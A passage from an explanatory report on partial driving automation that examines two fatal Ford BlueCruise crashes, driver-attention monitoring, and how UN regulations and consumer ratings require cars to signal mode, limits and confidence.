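Drivers can also misread why a system switched off. Super Cruise and Autopilot lock out drivers who ignore repeated attention reminders. When Mueller and colleagues asked about lockouts, seven people instead described the ordinary pause or shutdown that happens when a driver steers or accelerates, mistaking a normal mode change for a penalty.

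A graded confidence display would not show these drivers whether they or the system is steering. If designers added one before making the mode changes clear, drivers could easily think a falling bar meant that the system was about to switch off or already had.

### San Antonio: a driver who knew the mode

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. According to the NTSB, the road was straight, lit and almost empty, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds before the crash.

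The Ford's driver had owned the car from new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel. Both times he held the wheel within 2 seconds, so the mode signals were working and he understood them.

The driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car chimed 29 seconds before the crash, and again at 8 seconds, to warn him to look at the road. In the last 5 seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and otherwise looked at the screen. Neither he nor the car braked or steered away.

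The gaze camera's software still classed him as attentive throughout those 5 seconds, with medium to high confidence. Its timer restarted whenever he looked ahead for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, look ahead for 0.2 and repeat, spending 96% of the journey looking elsewhere without an alert.

He later told Ford that he did not recall any alerts and "was definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed this or been protecting himself, but his account conflicts with the log, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how attentively they drive.

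His short glances might have been enough if he had been expecting a hazard. In one laboratory experiment that the NTSB cites, people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. An alert that only brings the driver's eyes back to the road may therefore achieve little. A confidence signal could in principle do more by leading the driver to expect trouble at that moment, but only if the driver has found that it appears mainly when trouble is likely.

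### Philadelphia: a car detected too late

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph on a motorway in Philadelphia, in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The crash killed the Hyundai's driver and the driver of a broken-down Toyota he had stopped to help. This Mach-E saved more data, so the NTSB could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

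| Time before impact | What the car detected | What it signalled |
|---|---|---|
| 26 s | Driver looking away for at least 5 s | Visual alert and chime |
| 2.0–1.8 s | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead, to the right | Nothing |
| 1.6–0.6 s | No vehicle | Nothing |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead | Nothing |
| Last 0.2 s | A stationary vehicle less than 8 m ahead | Collision warning requested, but perhaps not delivered |

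The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the Hyundai. The Ford's driver did nothing. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A camera image shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel, but the gaze software classed her as attentive with high confidence. When investigators had another driver sit in the same position and look at a phone held there, the software always classed his gaze as on the windscreen.

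### The confidence figure in the log

The Philadelphia car's software combined camera and radar data and rated its confidence in the vehicle it had detected from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. The rating was 0 in every logged reading before the crash.

Even if Ford had displayed the figure, it would not have warned the driver before the crash that killed two people. The figure was 0 when the software was tracking a real moving car, when it detected no vehicle and when it finally detected the Hyundai, so a driver who saw it would have had no reason to pay more attention at one of these moments than at another.

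The figure is also only an estimate of whether an object is a hazard, not of whether the car can drive safely. A score of 0 meant that the car would not brake, but a display that read "hazard confidence: 0 of 5" could have reassured her, because most people would take it to mean that the road was clear.

A more sensitive alarm would not have helped either. The collision warning had no minimum confidence level, but the software requested it only in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash. Even if it had sounded when the system first detected the Hyundai, the driver would have had 0.4 seconds to react.

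These were silent failures in a system that was working as designed. A Ford spokesperson told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". A fault warning would therefore have stayed off.

### What the car could have signalled earlier

The car did not detect the Hyundai in time, but Ford already knew that the system was weak in such situations. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that the sensors have never recorded as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design because radar can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Emergency braking still operates at higher speeds, but Ford would not expect it to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary car at night at motorway speed.

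Hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph, but between 65 and 80 the cruise control does not respond to a stopped car. Steering and speed control stay on, and the icon does not show the difference. This closely resembles the lane-centring system in the theory section, which could be active without being competent. The owner's manual doesn't mention the 65 mph limit either, so a driver who had read all of it could still expect the car to slow down for a stopped car.

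A light that turned amber above 65 mph would have needed no camera or radar, and it would have been on before both crashes. But the San Antonio motorway has a 70 mph limit, so a driver there would see amber on almost every trip, and almost every trip would end safely. In terms of the inequality from the theory section, the light would flag nearly every failure of this kind, but the driver would probably soon catch no more of them than without it. The carmaker could instead lower the top speed of hands-free mode to match what the cruise control can handle, which would give the driver nothing to interpret.

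The car's swerve in Philadelphia is a more selective clue. When a vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, there is often something in front of it, so software could lower its confidence at that moment without detecting the obstacle itself. The Ford's record covers only the last 2 seconds, so nobody knows when the swerve began or how much warning it could have given. Drivers who were steering by hand in a simulator study that the NTSB cites needed about 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard after looking away, and a drunk driver with a phone would probably need longer.

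The same rule would not have worked in San Antonio. A driver there also changed lanes to avoid the Honda, but she estimated that she did so at least 5 seconds before the crash, and none of the Ford's systems recorded her car.

| Possible signal | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the detected object | Not recorded | 0.4 s before impact at best | Too late |
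| Amber above 65 mph | On well before the crash | On well before the crash | On for most motorway driving |
| Lower confidence after a car ahead swerves | Unlikely | Perhaps 2 s or more | Needs another car to reveal the danger |

In both crashes, the driver was already ignoring the road, so a signal would also have had to get the driver's attention. The San Antonio driver responded to a chime with a few short glances. Ford stressed in a statement reported by David Shepardson that one of the two drivers was impaired by alcohol. A better display would do little to help an impaired driver.

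The NTSB has found inattention linked to overreliance in every Level 2 crash it has investigated. In the Mountain View crash, which it investigated before these two, the driver of a Tesla was playing a game on his phone while the automation was on.

### What the crashes and surveys leave out

That record partly reflects which crashes the NTSB investigates. If an attentive driver notices a stopped car and steers round it, there is no crash to investigate. The cases can show how overreliance leads to a crash, but not how often overreliance occurs or how often drivers make up for the automation's failures.

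In both cases, another driver had just avoided the stopped vehicle. This doesn't show that automation caused the crashes, because the Ford drivers were also distracted, and distracted people hit stopped cars without automation too. One of the Ford drivers was also drunk and speeding.

A fair comparison would need crash rates with and without the automation on similar roads, which means knowing how many miles people drive with it on. US carmakers must report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems to the road-safety regulator, but without reliable mileage figures these reports can't be converted into crash rates. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, and Ford submitted 35.

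These numbers depend as much on how companies collect data as on safety. Tesla learned of the crash from data the car sent automatically in 83% of its reports. Ford's programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

The surveys have the opposite problem, because they cover people who like the technology enough to keep using it. Mueller and colleagues contacted 8,464 people but excluded 256 owners who never or almost never used their system, who may include those who trusted it least. The 53% therefore describes regular Super Cruise users in 2021, and the share among all owners could be lower.

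Missing crash data would also make it harder for a manufacturer to check a confidence display against real failures. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the car detected saved nothing about the crash. Two years later, investigators still could not establish whether the Ford had detected the Honda.

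## What regulations and consumer ratings require cars to signal

The hands-free icon in the Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia looked the same whether or not the cruise control would respond to a stopped car at the current speed. A regulator could require a car to show its mode, tell the driver when it reaches a limit, warn the driver before it reaches one, or display how confident it is. UN vehicle regulations, which apply in Europe and many other countries but not in the United States, require the first three to some extent but don't require a confidence display.

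| | Show the mode | Announce a limit reached | Warn before a limit | Show confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, hands on the wheel | Yes | If the car detects it | If detected, with "appropriate lead time" | No |
| Level 2, hands off | Yes | If the car detects it | If detected, at least 5 s before | No |
| Level 3 | Yes | Yes, with a takeover request | Yes, if the limit is foreseeable | No |

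### An icon that contains a judgment

The Level 2 rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024). A revised version, the 01 series (United Nations, 2025), added rules for hands-off driving.

Under Regulation 171, a system is active when it is assisting the driver and "considers itself to be within its system boundaries". The manufacturer sets these boundaries, which are measurable limits within which the system is designed to help. If the system detects that it is outside them, it must notify the driver immediately and go into standby, where it stops steering or controlling speed.

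The car must show whether it is active or in standby. Unlike an ordinary mode indicator, this one can be wrong even when nothing has malfunctioned, because the car may have left its operating boundaries without detecting it. The "active" icon is therefore a two-level confidence signal.

Manufacturers must also prevent the system from switching rapidly between the two modes. If a car went into standby whenever its confidence fell below 50%, the icon would flicker when its confidence wavered between 48% and 52%. Engineers could make the system go into standby below 40% and become available again only above 60%, but two cars that were both 50% confident could then show different icons, depending on whether their confidence had been falling or rising.

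The 01 series also requires a car that allows hands-off driving to show clearly when hands-off driving is allowed, without actively encouraging drivers to let go. If the car can start manoeuvres such as lane changes, it must show whether it may do so by itself or only after the driver starts or confirms them.

The system must continuously display the speed limit it has determined for the road, which lets the driver check it. If the screen shows 70 and the roadside sign shows 50, an attentive driver can see the mistake, even if the car is completely confident. No similar clause requires the car to show which vehicles or pedestrians it has detected.

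### Limits the car can and cannot detect

Under the UNECE regulation, the system "shall aim to detect the applicable system boundaries". The regulation uses "shall" for duties the system must always meet and "shall aim to" for duties it cannot meet in every circumstance. The car therefore has to announce every boundary it detects, but it may fail to detect some.

Manufacturers must list the boundaries that their systems cannot detect and convince the approval authority that failing to detect them does not make the systems unsafe. They must also give drivers free material that explains the system's boundaries. A driver might learn from a video that the system works poorly on a certain kind of road, but she would have to recognise that road herself.

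If the car detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". The 01 series is more specific about hands-off driving, which it allows only on motorways and up to 130 km/h. If the car detects a coming boundary that requires the driver's hands on the wheel, it must ask for them at least 5 seconds before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 180 metres in that time.

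If the car detects the limit later than that, it must tell the driver to take over the steering at once, unless it will keep steering after the driver's hands are back on the wheel. The manufacturer must also show that drivers can handle such late warnings. For hands-off driving, the manufacturer may not assume that a driver needs less than 1 second to respond and take the wheel, unless it has specific measures to keep the car controllable.

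Ford's cruise control did not respond to stopped cars above 65 mph. Under Regulation 171, a manufacturer could declare such a speed as a boundary, and the car could easily detect when it passed that speed and notify the driver. But because the manufacturer sets the boundaries, it could perhaps treat the weakness as a general limitation instead and explain it only in the information for drivers. The approval authority would have to decide whether this was acceptable.

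The 01 series requires the car to handle some hazards by itself. A system that allows hands-off driving must avoid a collision in a test where the vehicle ahead suddenly changes lanes, as one probably did just before the Philadelphia crash. This requirement helps a driver even if she never sees a warning.

### Warnings about the driver's attention

The most detailed timings concern the driver rather than the machine. If she looks away, the car must ask her to look at the road, repeat the request more forcefully, order her to take control and finally begin a safe stop. The table shows the latest time each step may begin if she never looks back.

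| Step | Hands on the wheel | Hands off, at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 3.5 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 6.5 s |
| Order to take control | 13 s | 11.5 s |
| Start of the safe stop | 18 s | 16.5 s |

For hands-off driving between 60 and 130 km/h, the time allowed before the first request falls steadily with speed:

seconds = 5 − 1.5 × (speed − 60) / 70.

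At 100 km/h, the result is about 4.1 seconds. The time limit is shorter at higher speeds, but a car still travels farther within it, about 126 metres in 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h compared with 83 metres in 5 seconds at 60 km/h.

Under Regulation 171, a glance at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds before it can count as renewed attention, the same minimum that Ford's attention timer used. Manufacturers must also deal with repeated short glances away from the road. The 01 series adds that the car must repeat a request immediately if the driver responds by looking up, then looks away for at least 1 of the next 2 seconds.

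The attention rules also affect where designers can put a confidence display. For monitoring, the rules do not count the dashboard and instrument panel as places a driver needs to look. A driver who studied a confidence bar there would count as looking away from the road, and the car might warn her. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer lights at the edge of vision, vibration or perhaps a head-up display.

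The original text required a car to lock out an inattentive driver for the rest of the journey only after the car had begun more than one safe stop. The United Nations text requires a lockout of at least 30 minutes after the first such stop, and also after repeated orders to take control or repeated stronger requests. When a lockout occurs, the car must ask the driver, no later than when she switches the car off, to read the information material. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that it cannot guarantee that drivers will understand this material.

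### When the driver may stop watching

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. The version in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to *UN R157* (2022), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs.

If the car can foresee the end of the section where it can drive itself, it must issue a takeover request early enough that it can still stop by itself before that point. The request must become more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop, normally at least 10 seconds after the request.

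As soon as the car asks the driver to take over, it must also suspend any built-in display she is using for something other than driving, as UNECE explains in the introduction. Gerber and colleagues tested interruptions that began when uncertainty was high, but the regulation requires one only at the takeover request. Until then, the driver may keep watching a film even as the car becomes less confident.

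Regulators can also restrict a function instead of adding a warning. A 2025 supplement allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the car can judge how fast other traffic is approaching and respond to it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025). The driver therefore does not have to interpret an uncertain reading about traffic behind her.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a regulation for automated driving systems, including driverless ones. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as based on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives the regulation's number as 185.

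A safety case gives an approval authority evidence of the car's competence before the car goes on sale. This suits a driverless car, whose passengers may have no steering wheel and could do little if a display showed the car's confidence falling. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

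### More automation at Level 2

The forum also adopted the 02 series of Regulation 171 at its June 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). UN amendments are normally open to objections for six months after notification, so the new version could not take effect before the end of 2026.

The 01 series lets a car start manoeuvres by itself only on motorways, and only while it requires the driver's hands on the wheel. The 02 series relaxes this, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026). It lets a car overtake without the driver's confirmation on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel, or on any road with hands on the wheel.

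ETSC objects that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, and that looking at the road does not guarantee readiness to act. In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE also warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less, and that monitoring systems cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere. The two disagree about whether the safeguards are strong enough to justify the extra automation.

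Some governments had doubts too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) includes minutes of the January meeting where the UN working party on automated vehicles approved the draft. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair of the working party said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

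Norway also worried that the extensions might make driver assistance too similar to automated driving. If a car overtakes by itself while the driver's hands are in her lap, an icon has to make it clear to her that she is still driving.

China was still developing its own national standard at the time of that meeting, and its representative said the country was following the UN regulation closely. In May 2026, China objected to a proposed category of "highway-like" roads, which does not fit its road classification. The proposal would allow hands-off driving on such roads under the 01 series (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The working party sent an amended version for a vote in November 2026.

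### A recall in place of a rule

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. In 2023, none of those standards specified how a Level 2 system should show its mode or warn of its limits. That year, the road-safety regulator NHTSA instead treated the weak protection against misuse in Tesla's Autopilot as a safety defect.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to update their software. The update made visual alerts more prominent, made the steering function easier to turn on, and added checks on drivers who used it. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to the function. The changes were meant to keep drivers attentive, and none showed how well the car was likely to handle the road ahead.

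NHTSA closed its original Autopilot investigation in April 2024, having found a serious gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had since crashed. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

A recall can address a pattern of crashes that nobody foresaw, but only after the cars are on the road. UN approval comes before sale, although UNECE also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use. ETSC argues that Europe is still "driving blind" because it has no central agency like NHTSA to collect and investigate crash reports. A European regulator would therefore find it harder to discover that cars were crashing while their icons showed "active".

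### What earns points in consumer ratings

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, published its first grades for assisted driving in 2020. It scored vehicle assistance, driver engagement and safety backup, each out of 100. Driver engagement covered the system's status display, driver monitoring, how well the steering cooperated with the driver, and whether the manufacturer named and advertised the system honestly. The total was the safety-backup score plus the lower of the other two.

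Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 for vehicle assistance, 36 for driver engagement and 95 for safety backup. Euro NCAP adds the lower of the first two scores to the third, so the Tesla's total was 131, compared with 174 for the Mercedes GLE. If Euro NCAP had ignored driver engagement, the Tesla's total would have been 182. The formula prevents a carmaker from making up for poor communication with better automation. Euro NCAP also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the car could drive itself.

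Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols reorganise its main star rating into four stages. The first, called Safe Driving, includes driver monitoring and driving assistance. Credit for these features still depends on how well the car monitors and helps the driver, and a car can earn it without a graded estimate of its own competence.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, rates only the safeguards around partial automation. In March 2024, it rated 14 systems and found one acceptable (Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive), two marginal and 11 poor, including Ford's BlueCruise. The criteria include monitoring of the driver's eyes and hands, escalating reminders and an emergency procedure for drivers who do not respond. IIHS also wants drivers to start or confirm every automatic lane change, so a car that changed lanes without this, as the UN's 02 series allows, would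 score lower.

Both schemes give carmakers a reason to improve their warnings, but each result captures a single point in time, so the results do not show whether any carmaker changed a design to get a better rating. To find out, researchers would have to compare successive versions of the same systems and rule out regulation and recalls as the causes of any improvement.

### Why regulators prefer a boundary

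The rules mostly call for announcing the limits of a system's competence rather than showing how competent it is. Bocharov (2021) set out early principles for Regulation 171 that already took this approach. They make the system available only within defined boundaries, which the manufacturer has to describe. They also call for giving the driver enough information to supervise the system, but that need not include a confidence level.

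UNECE does not explain why it left out a graded display, but one likely reason is that a boundary is much easier to test. Authorities can drive a car towards the end of a motorway and check whether the warning comes in time. If a manufacturer claimed that its system fails on no more than one stretch in 10,000 when its display shows the highest confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 such stretches without a failure to support the claim at the 95% level of statistical confidence. The result would apply only to roads and weather like those in the test.

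Another likely reason is consistency. UNECE would like a common standard for displays and messages, so that drivers can move safely between cars from different manufacturers. It already requires signals to be "unambiguous". A reading of 70% might be hard to defend as unambiguous unless every carmaker used the same scale and drivers knew what to do at each level.

The main drawback of a boundary is that it hides differences between the conditions inside it. Light and heavy rain may both fall within the boundary, so the driver would see the same icon in both even if the system performs much better in one. This may matter little if drivers would reduce a graded display to two levels anyway, as most people did with a four-level alarm in a laboratory. A boundary also has a clear consequence, because when the car detects it, the assistance normally ends and the driver has to act.

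Regulation 171 does not forbid a graded display. It requires signals that "actively encourage driver understanding of the state of the system, its capabilities" and the driver's responsibilities, and a manufacturer could argue that a confidence bar does this. The manufacturer would still have to satisfy the authority that the bar was clear and did not encourage drivers to rely too much on the car. That is hard to show without testing how drivers behave when the bar shows high confidence and the car is wrong.
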